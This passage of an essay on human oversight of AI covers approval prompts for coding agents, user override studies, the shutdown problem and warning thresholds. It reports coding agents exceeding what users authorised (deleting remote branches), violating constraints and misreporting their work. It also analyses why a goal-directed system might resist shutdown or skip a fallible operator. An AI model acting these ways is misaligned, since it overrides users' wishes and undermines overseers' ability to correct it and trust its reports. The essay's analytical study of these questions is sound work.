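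A clinician who changes an argument therefore changes the recommendation. The system uses the same general graphs for all patients, so the correction also applies to later patients who meet the argument's conditions. Dejl and colleagues report that contesting a single case substantially improved the system's performance. A mistaken correction would also carry over, so a hospital would have reason to review changes before they apply to other patients.

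The test covered 360 invented patients and nine treatments. The correct answers came from rules that an oncologist helped write and reviewed. With the language model Qwen3-30B, the best version of ArgEval gave an acceptable score in 88.2% of cases, compared with 86.3% from asking the model directly. With gpt-oss-20b, ArgEval's best result was 84.9%, compared with 87.8% from asking directly. The worst version of ArgEval reached only 44.3%. The scoring was also fairly lenient, since 0.4 counted as correct for both "maybe recommended" and "not recommended". On this evidence, using a graph to make the decision need not reduce accuracy much, but the result depends heavily on how the designers set it up.

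ArgEval still relies on a language model to write the arguments and read the case. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the formal guarantees of such systems hold only if the extracted arguments are accurate and complete. In the hiring example, the program could calculate the grounded set perfectly and still reject the applicant because the model had read "parental leave" as "unemployed". *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) also calls reliable extraction a core bottleneck, and warns that users may enter misleading evidence, by accident or on purpose. It suggests limiting who can contribute and giving more weight to trusted sources. Those limits could also shut out an operator with a good objection unless she had permission to contribute.

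### "Allow this action?"

An AI agent carries out a task by taking many actions on its own with software tools. A coding agent, for example, may edit files and run hundreds of commands before it finishes, too many for its user to realistically argue about each one. A common safeguard is for the agent to pause before an action and ask the user to allow it.

She often learns too little from the question. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists what determines whether an action is authorised: who delegated the task and through which agents, what the operation is and what it will affect, its exact settings, the limits of the delegation, the time and context, and where the instruction came from. The paper concludes that few documented deployments reliably make an agent's actions traceable to a person, keep them within what that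 person delegated, and let her contest them afterwards.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the AI company's incident log. A user asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of a program. The agent found branches on a remote server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A prompt that showed just the command would have given the user the agent's conclusion without its premises. The user would not have seen that the agent had guessed what "old branches" covered, or known whether colleagues still needed the branches or anyone could restore them. A better prompt would include this information and offer to delete only the local copies.

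Approval tiers limit checks to actions that could do real damage. In Anthropic's design, the agent can read and search files without asking. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can review those edits and version control keeps the earlier versions. Most other actions, including web requests and commands that could affect other systems, go through an automated check. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user to step in.

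In tests of this design, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, all of which the company treated as harmless. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, though such a small sample gives only a rough estimate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes doesn't authorise overwriting a shared history. So an automated approver can also misjudge what the user delegated.

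Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the check because the agent's arguments could lead it to allow something dangerous. But in the hiring example, the system's reply about the leave dates was worth considering. A designer could allow claims that someone can verify, such as a date in a file, and exclude an agent's unsupported assurance that an action is safe.

Interruption lets a user object after the agent has started, without having to approve every step. It works only if she notices the problem in time, and stopping a task halfway can leave files in an unintended state. If the agent saves a copy before each major change, she can undo the changes after interrupting. Actions that can't be undone, such as sending confidential data to a stranger, need approval in advance. Holding an email for ten minutes before it is sent gives her time to cancel it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse,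 Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act may not fit this arrangement well.

### How often people approve, interrupt and correct agents

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to take an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those actions are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A plan gives them more to judge than a single command does, though they may also reject one just to refine it before work begins.

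Anthropic also tested whether people notice danger by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

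The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was making the automated check the default for many customers. But the gap is large, and the decline over a session is what one would expect if repeated requests wear people down. For major changes to live systems, the company still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

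Users object much more often after seeing what an agent has done than while it is working. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected coding sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. These developers were early adopters working in public, so other users may behave differently. Many of their corrections probably reflected a change of mind or a vague request rather than a dangerous mistake by the agent.

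Users seem to move from approving actions to interrupting them as they gain experience. The Decoder reported, from an earlier Anthropic study, that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users check fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. That may be a sensible use of their attention, if they can recognise when something is going wrong.

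An agent doesn't always give way when a user objects. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions where a developer's reaction showed that the agent had gone wrong. In 38% of episodes, the agent had violated an explicit constraint. Some agents kept asking for confirmation, or marked tasks as done without approval, even after repeated complaints. In 23% of episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. A user who relies on the agent's report may believe a correction has taken effect when it hasn't.

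Tang and colleagues found a resolution in only 9.33% of the logged episodes, and 91.49% of those resolutions required an explicit correction from the user. But developers may have fixed the unresolved problems themselves outside the chat. Tang and colleagues also counted only problems that drew a complaint or correction, so they missed any that an agent noticed and repaired first.

### Would a goal-directed system want to be corrected?

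Unlike an argument graph, a system that plans its actions to achieve a goal might have an incentive to resist correction, because an operator who stops or corrects it could prevent it from achieving that goal. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction without resisting. Leofante and colleagues regard corrigibility as a way for users to contest decisions, but think research on it has focused narrowly on systems that optimise for reward.

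Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the question in 2017 with a model called the off-switch game. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. It wants what the human wants but is unsure how good the action would be for her. Let *U* be the value of the action to the human, where switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of *E[U]*. If the human knows *U* and chooses rationally, she allows the action only when *U* is positive, so asking her is worth

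*E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)*

Asking her is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is better than both if the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a harmful one −20. The table compares a perfect operator with one who stops 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and 3% of good ones.

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Ask a perfect operator | Ask the fallible operator |
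|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.35 |

When the robot is 70% confident, it should ask even the fallible operator. At 95%, it does slightly better by acting without her, because her mistakes would outweigh the few bad actions she would rightly stop. So a robot that reasons this way accepts correction only while it is uncertain enough and the operator is reliable enough.

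In this game, an operator's decision to press the switch works like a defeater because it is evidence that the action is bad. A robot that is already certain whether the action is good learns nothing from that decision. The robot also has less reason to defer as it learns what the operator wants, which is reasonable if it has learned correctly. But Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that the incentive to accept shutdown can disappear when the robot's model of human preferences contains errors, which is when the operator most needs the switch.

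*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, asks whether a system could accept shutdown without treating the operator as a source of evidence. It considers an agent that has one goal while it runs and another once someone presses a shutdown button. Suppose that finishing its task is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down on request is worth 4. The agent then has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, whereas if shutting down were worth 12, it would have a reason to get someone to press it. Adding exactly 6 to the original 4 makes the agent indifferent, so it gains nothing by interfering with the operator's choice. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, and wouldn't repair a broken one if the repair set back its task at all.

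Elliott Thornley argued in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that the difficulty is general. His theorems show that agents that meet some seemingly innocent conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. He proposes training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later. This differs from valuing the two equally because a small bonus for one option wouldn't create a preference, as in Raz's choice between law and the clarinet. The bonus would therefore give the agent no reason to seek or avoid shutdown. The agent could still prefer good work to bad work over any given period. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents along these lines in small simulated worlds, which is far from showing that the method works for agents that write software.

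An agent that accepts shutdown may still be bad at accepting objections. It could let someone stop it and explain its mistake, then carry out the same plan when restarted. Tang and colleagues attributed 74% of constraint violations by coding agents to a failure to follow instructions. The figure is approximate because their automated judge identified causes correctly only about 72% of the time, but it suggests that the agents usually lost track of what the user wanted rather than protecting a goal of their own. Having the software check each action against a list of the user's constraints might therefore help today's users more than solving the shutdown problem would.

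## Do operators overrule the right decisions when they see defeaters?

A system that accepts every override will also accept mistaken ones, so a warning that leads to more overrides isn't necessarily a good one. If a benefits official starts rejecting a third of the system's fraud flags instead of a quarter, she may have become better at spotting bad flags, or just more suspicious of all of them.

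Psychologists separate these two possibilities with signal detection theory, which they use to study how well people can tell a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI, where the signals are inaccurate or unfair outputs.

### Suspicion and sensitivity

Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that an operator overrides, and *F* the share of correct outputs that she overrides. Her sensitivity *d′* and her criterion *c* are

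*d′ = z(H) − z(F)* and *c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means the operator overrides correct outputs at the same rate as wrong ones. A low criterion means she overrides readily, whether the output is correct or wrong.

The table applies this to a hypothetical official.

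| | Wrong flags overridden | Correct flags overridden | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Warnings that make her more suspicious | 63% | 40% | 0.59 | −0.04 |
| Warnings that help her find errors | 58% | 10% | 1.48 | 0.54 |

Both kinds of warning help her catch more errors, but the first also doubles her harmful overrides and doesn't make her any better at telling good flags from bad. Only an improvement in that ability, called sensitivity, shows that a defeater is working as evidence.

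An operator can raise her sensitivity across all cases without examining the warned cases especially well. If the warning appears mostly on wrong flags, she only has to override a little more often whenever she sees it. This doesn't help if the warning appears equally often on right and wrong flags.

How readily she should override depends on how often the system is wrong and what each mistake costs. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people work with AI, the best policy is to act when the evidence of an error has a likelihood ratio above

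*β\* = [P(correct) / P(wrong)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]*

Here *V_CR* is the value of leaving a correct output alone, *C_FA* the cost of a harmful override, *V_H* the value of a corrective override and *C_M* the cost of missing an error. Suppose the system is right 75% of the time and the second fraction equals 1. The operator should then override only if the evidence is more than three times as likely when the output is wrong as when it is correct. With a sensitivity of 0.3, she would hardly ever have evidence that strong, so she should almost never override. With a sensitivity of 2, she could override about 67% of wrong outputs and 6% of correct ones. Her final decisions would then be right 87% of the time, compared with 75% for the system alone.

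An office could measure this by planting known errors among real cases. One official might see only four of them and could easily catch all four. Her rate would then be 1, and *z*(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the number she caught and one to the number she saw, which gives her a rate of 4.5/5, or 90%.

### Two assessments of a used car

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested a display that could have worked as a defeater. They recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience of buying or assessing used cars but didn't do it professionally. Each participant saw photographs and technical specifications for 16 listings and decided whether each price was reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had already decided the correct answers.

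GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. Every participant saw the combined recommendation. Half of them also saw the two separate assessments, which could reveal a conflict between the photographs and the specifications. Half of each of these two groups also received written explanations, which made four groups of 60.

The table gives their results. The override rates come from the published shares of trials, and the last two columns follow from those rates.

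| What participants saw | Right decisions | Wrong advice overridden | Correct advice overridden | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined recommendation only | 61.8% | 44% | 32% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Plus separate assessments | 63.1% | 36% | 28% | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Plus an explanation | 63.9% | 40% | 28% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Plus both | 66.9% | 35% | 23% | 0.38 | 0.56 |

Across all groups, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. The AI was right in 75% of trials, so they overrode about 28% of its correct recommendations and 39% of its wrong ones. That is a very low sensitivity (d′) of about 0.3. Participants in every group would have done better by always following the AI.

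The fuller displays mainly made people more reluctant to override. This improved their decisions, because the AI was better at the task than they were, but they also caught fewer of its errors. Showing the separate assessments raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, and cut the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%. Right decisions rose by 2.2 percentage points overall, which was not statistically significant. Explanations did slightly better. They also led people to follow more of the correct advice, and the drop in overrides of wrong advice was small enough to be chance.

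Showing participants the two separate assessments had nearly all its effect in cases where the assessments agreed. In those cases, it raised adherence to correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments conflicted, participants followed 69% of correct advice and overrode 46% or 47% of wrong advice whether or not they could see the conflict. Visible agreement acted like one of Klein's "confirmers", the signs that a system is reliable in a particular case, and people trusted it too much.

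### When conflict is no evidence of error

Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its assessments agreed or conflicted. People therefore trusted the agreement too much, since it didn't make the AI more likely to be right. Any change in their behaviour came from seeing the agreement or conflict rather than from a difference in the quality of the advice.

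However, the conflict wasn't a defeater by the probabilistic definitions, because it didn't make the advice any less likely to be right. Participants who ignored it were right to do so, but they couldn't have known that because nobody told them which of their answers were correct. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people take agreement as reassurance without checking whether it is informative, but much weaker evidence about how they would respond to a warning that did predict errors.

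Suppose the AI had been right in 90% of the cases where its assessments agreed and 60% of those where they conflicted, and that people had behaved as they did. Showing the separate assessments would then have raised people's sensitivity from about 0.39 to 0.51. But people would have caught slightly fewer errors than without them, 42% compared with 44%, because they became more trusting when the assessments agreed and no more suspicious when they conflicted.

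The display had another weakness as a defeater. Both assessments came from the same model and could share its mistakes. Participants already had the photographs and specifications, so they learned something about how the AI had reached its recommendation but nothing new about the car. A mechanic's report would have given them new evidence. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict. This would avoid the false reassurance at first, although users might soon learn that no warning means the assessments agree.

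People do seem to use a contradiction when it is a sign of error. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked people factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional AI model, half of which were wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and also when the answer came with clickable sources.

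A smaller study by the same researchers suggests that sources help because checking them lets people catch errors. Sixteen people used ChatGPT to answer questions, including one about doubling grains of rice across the squares of a Go board. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant accepted its answer at first, then checked a source and corrected it. Participants reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. But in four of the 30 cases where people looked at sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

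### Does it help to show an alternative?

Designers might hope to offset a recommendation's influence by showing the case against it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested something close to this with 290 people and a word puzzle. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a theme was present, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The study's criterion measures how much evidence a person needs before saying that the theme is present.

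A plain recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19 compared with having no AI. The criterion was still 0.21 lower with added tools for exploring other interpretations, and 0.34 lower with an explanation and uncertainty cues. Only people who got the tools without a recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as those working alone, and they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who got a plain recommendation. None of the designs detectably changed sensitivity, and overall accuracy was similar in every group. If the same holds elsewhere, adding defeaters to a recommendation may not restore the judgement an operator would have made without the recommendation.

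*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and AI together could outperform either one alone. People saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. The 1,886 questions covered specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deception. Excluding one very easy set of questions, the AI, GPT-5-mini, answered 68.9% correctly. Replacing some of its answers with human ones, depending on how confident the person and the AI each were, raised this only to 69.3%.

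One reason was that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The AI's confidence was also similar for its right and wrong answers, so a low-confidence warning would have been a poor undercutting defeater. GPT-5-mini is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a more accurate system would probably leave people even fewer errors to catch.

Xu and colleagues tested the two-answer display on the 191 questions where the AI was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. The display mostly helped people when the AI was right. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on those questions, but by only 5.3 points where the AI was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance.

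Breaking a question into parts and having people answer only those the AI was unsure of raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but did not raise it on detecting deception. Xu and colleagues think the parts in the deception task covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

These results are consistent with earlier research. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments, in which Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. That average covers many kinds of tasks and displays, and most of the displays weren't designed as defeaters.

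### Second opinions and panels of advisers

Another AI or a colleague could supply a rebutting defeater by disagreeing. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), by Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin, is an earlier test of this. When people always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation, they followed wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, which looks like a change of criterion. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from a person or another model. When people could choose when to ask a peer, they sometimes followed wrong advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often, perhaps because they asked when they had a reason to doubt the AI.

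More advisers bring more pressure to conform. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people predict incomes, reoffending and the outcomes of speed dates, with advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with a small panel than with a single adviser, but a larger panel did not improve accuracy further. They relied too much on a panel that agreed, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. When the panel was widely split, they became confused and used the advice less well. So one clear objection may be more useful to an operator than several conflicting ones.

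Experts who are motivated to win respond to agreement in much the same way. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran a trivia tournament for 23 experienced players, who worked in teams with two AIs chosen from a pool of 16. On the collaborative questions, each team agreed on its own answer, saw both AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

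When two AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one of them was right. Teams did worst when one AI repeated their mistake, failing to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct one more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall.

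Teams in the tournament still achieved complementarity. They were right 42.8% of the time on their own and 81.7% after seeing the AIs' answers, while always picking the better of the two AIs would have given 77.6%. The questions helped, because their writers had tried to make them hard for people and machines in different ways. With practice, teams also got better at choosing between AIs that disagreed, picking the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. Confidence scores helped little, since the decisions that teams based on them were right only 52.3% of the time. Unlike the car buyers, the players could see which AIs tended to be right and learn from it.

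### Judging first, and admitting ignorance

An older remedy is to ask people to think before they see or accept advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach, called "cognitive forcing", in 2021. According to Mishra and colleagues, it reduced overreliance but took more effort. It may also make people cling to their first answer.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses, faked videos and predictions of rearrest. People usually kept their own judgement when it differed from the AI's. They switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where the AI was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These pooled figures imply a sensitivity of about 0.4, close to that of the car buyers.

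Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately, and that a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In their simulations this was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Yet the tiebreakers were hardly better than people given ordinary advice at telling when the AI was right. They sided with it in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, which is a sensitivity of about 0.5. They agreed with the AI more often, which raised accuracy because it was right in 77% of all cases. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice. An organisation that employs operators mainly to catch the machine's errors might therefore prefer ordinary advice, even though it is less accurate overall.

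An operator who has only an undercutting defeater may have to conclude that she doesn't know the answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that people rarely do this when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong.

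In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. When the experiment was repeated with prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it. Access to the AI also made people more confident and less accurate. In the second study, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, and the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The effect was just as strong when people saw the advice without asking for it.

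These experiments suggest that a ready answer on the screen can weaken the effect of a warning shown with it. An operator may read that an output is unreliable and still use it because she has no alternative, much like the user of the coin-flipping algorithm. The experiments don't show that undercutting defeaters fail, because no participant saw a warning about the AI.

### Unfamiliar cases

Out-of-distribution warnings rest on the assumption that people can do something useful when a case is unlike the AI's training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested part of that assumption in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* by varying the cases rather than any warning about them.

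In two of Liu and colleagues' tasks, both on predicting reoffending, people followed the AI's wrong predictions less often in unfamiliar cases than in familiar ones, and occasionally did slightly better than the AI alone. In a third task, guessing someone's profession from a short biography, people agreed with the AI more often in unfamiliar cases. So unfamiliarity alone doesn't reliably make people more careful. A warning might help, but we can't tell from these results.

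They also let participants change a person's details and watch the prediction change. A bias warning based on flipsets would do this automatically. Participants liked the feature, but it didn't improve their decisions. In the reoffending tasks, they became more likely to fixate on traits such as age and race, and made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. A warning that a protected trait changed the result might have the same effect if it draws the operator's attention to the trait without making clear that the trait should not count.

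### The hotline in Allegheny County

The best evidence that people can catch a machine's errors comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-welfare hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which calls to investigate. The score estimated how likely a child was to be removed from home or reported again. Calls with the highest predicted risk of removal carried a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated.

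The software sometimes misread information about a family as zero, so some scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others, which corresponds to a sensitivity of nearly 0.8. They also seem to have picked the right calls, since more than half of the investigations into underestimated cases led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% for the other calls in that range.

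Workers did worse when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those that should not have had the label. The implied sensitivity is only about 0.2 or 0.3, so on these calls they were hardly better than the car buyers. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged overrides, but that would mainly affect the criterion.

Workers hadn't ignored the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have deserved the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%. But they may have reached sensible decisions by weighing the score against everything else they knew, without ever noticing that a particular score was wrong. A "wrong" score in this study is also one that the model should not have displayed, which isn't quite the same as a wrong prediction about a child.

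### Information, stakes or expertise?

The hotline workers most likely did so well on the underestimated calls because they had independent information. They had heard the caller and could open the county's records, which held the correct details even when the score had treated them as zero. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, whether people catch errors depends partly on how detectable the errors are, and a family history wrongly read as zero is very easy to detect. The records would have helped much less if the model had used accurate data but learned a false pattern from it.

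Most of the laboratory results fit this explanation. The car buyers' display and the second answer in Xu and colleagues' study both came from the model that had produced the recommendation, and neither did much to help people catch the model's errors. Clickable sources, which Kim and colleagues varied experimentally, did help. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the hotline tool displayed a score without the details behind it. Showing those details might have exposed the fault, but workers might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

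The workers were also dealing with real children, whereas most laboratory participants risk nothing by being wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues tested small stakes by paying people 10 cents for each correct answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one. In the third study, which reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with access to AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, and gave correct answers 16% of the time instead of 11%. People without AI still declined far more often, at 41%. Stakes as high as a child's safety might have a larger effect, but they can only motivate an operator to look for evidence, which must also be available to her.

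Expertise helped people judge advice in some studies but not in others. In Mishra and colleagues' study, participants who knew more about cars were more likely to override wrong advice. Benk and Miller found that people with more knowledge of the task had higher sensitivity, but an AI recommendation shifted their criterion just as much as anyone else's. In Berger and colleagues' data, people who were good at a task on their own weren't systematically better at judging the AI's advice about it. The strongest trivia teams were especially prone to keep a wrong answer when an AI agreed with it.

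The hotline workers had more specific expertise, because they had learned to assess calls before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who started after the tool arrived would do as well, and think these newer workers may need training to use the other sources.

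## When does overriding cost more than it saves?

Most systems that people oversee are right far more often than they are wrong, so an operator has many more chances to spoil a correct output than to fix a wrong one. Even an operator as good at spotting errors as the Allegheny hotline workers could make the results worse overall. Whether she does depends on how common the system's errors are and how much harm comes from overriding a correct output compared with accepting a wrong one.

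### The rule for a single decision

An operator should override an output if

*pB > (1 − p)C + T*

Here *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, given everything she knows about the case. *B* is the harm she avoids by replacing a wrong output, and *C* is the harm she causes by replacing a correct one. *T* is the cost of the time the override takes, including any delay to other cases. Rearranging the rule gives the lowest chance of error that justifies an override:

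*p > (C + T) / (B + C)*

If wrongly overriding a system's output would do as much harm as wrongly accepting it, and the time an override takes doesn't matter, an operator should override only when the output is more likely to be wrong than right.

In a benefits office, wrongly stopping a payment and wrongly making one rarely do equal harm. Suppose that stopping an honest family's payment does €3,000 worth of harm, paying a fraudulent claim costs €1,000, and clearing a flag takes €50 of staff time. The official should then clear a flagged claim if the chance that it is honest exceeds 1,050/4,000, or about 26%. A flagged claim in the hypothetical office had a 47% chance of being fraudulent and so a 53% chance of being honest, which means that at these costs a flag alone should never stop a payment there. If the €3,000 and €1,000 figures were swapped, the official would need to be about 76%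 sure that the claim was honest before clearing it.

The rule assumes that an override replaces a wrong decision with the right one. That holds when there are only two options, but a doctor who rejects one unsuitable treatment may pick another unsuitable one, which makes *B* smaller. *T* excludes the time the operator has already spent checking, because she can't get it back. Checking time counts in the earlier decision about whether to check at all, and it adds up when a system issues thousands of warnings.

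### A warning on 10,000 decisions

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. A warning appears on 60% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the correct ones, producing 300 genuine warnings and 950 false ones. Only 24% of the 1,250 warnings are genuine, even though a wrong decision is six times as likely as a correct one to carry a warning.

If operators override 80% of the outputs with genuine warnings and 20% of those with false ones, they fix 240 errors and introduce 190, so the total falls from 500 to 450. If they override 30% of the outputs with false warnings instead of 20%, they introduce 285 errors and the total rises to 545, which is worse than never overriding. They break even at just over 25%.

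Those operators would still be much better at telling right outputs from wrong ones than most people in the experiments. Their sensitivity would be about 1.4, compared with 0.3 for the car buyers. Operators who behaved like the car buyers, overriding 39% of wrong outputs and 28% of correct ones, would fix 117 errors and introduce 266 new ones.

At three minutes each, the warnings take 62.5 hours to review. In the better case, operators spend 75 minutes for each error they remove on balance. That much work is justified if each error would put an innocent person in jail, but not if it would only send an email to the wrong folder.

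### Setting the threshold by the stakes

A warning usually appears when an output's estimated chance of being wrong exceeds a threshold the designer sets. Suppose a stricter threshold produces warnings on 40% of the wrong outputs and 3% of the correct ones. The table compares the two thresholds, assuming operators still override 80% of the wrong outputs that carry warnings and 20% of the correct ones that do.

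| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 1,250 | 485 |
| Share that are genuine | 24% | 41% |
| Errors fixed | 240 | 160 |
| Errors made | 190 | 57 |
| Net benefit if both mistakes cost 1 | 50 | 103 |
| Net benefit if a missed error costs 10 | 2,210 | 1,543 |
| Hours of review | 62.5 | 24 |

When missing an error is as bad as a harmful override, the strict threshold does twice as much good in less than half the time. When missing an error is ten times as bad, the lenient threshold is better despite its false alarms.

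A designer can apply the same reasoning to a single warning. Let *q* be the chance that the output is wrong before anyone checks it, *h* the chance that the operator overrides it if it is wrong, and *f* the chance that she overrides it if it is correct. If *R* is the cost of the review, the warning is worth showing when

*qhB > (1 − q)fC + R*

With *h* at 80%, *f* at 20% and a negligible review cost, *q* has to exceed 20% if the harms are equal, but only 2.4% if a missed error is ten times as bad. The designer should apply this test to the weakest warnings rather than the average one. Moving from the strict threshold to the lenient one adds 765 warnings, of which 13% are genuine. These extra warnings do more harm than good if the harms are equal, but are well worth having if a missed error is ten times as bad.

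Data can't settle how much worse one kind of mistake is than another. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the choice of threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter".

### When people stop reading the warnings

So far we have assumed that operators treat each warning the same however many they see, which is doubtful in safety-critical work. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few dangers as possible, so most alarms are false. People then respond to alarms more slowly or less often, which researchers call the "cry wolf" phenomenon.

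Hospitals have some of the largest counts. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied alerts shown in 2023 when staff at a large Alabama hospital prescribed a drug to which the patient might be allergic. Staff dismissed 98.9% of the 101,492 alerts. (Hospitals call this "overriding" the alert, but in this report it counts as keeping the original decision.) If operators dismissed warnings at that rate in the invented example, 1,250 warnings would lead to about 14 overrides.

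Many of the dismissals were probably right. Fewer than 10% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 52% of all cases, the patient had already received the prescribed drug after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues think a hospital could perhaps safely suppress such alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* also warns against treating a dismissed alert as proof of fatigue or unsafe care.

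But staff also dismissed 98.5% of the alerts for potentially life-threatening reactions, almost the same share as for milder ones. Doctors told the researchers informally that they often expected an alert and picked a meaningless reason for dismissing it. Someone who does this would probably not notice the rare alert that matters.

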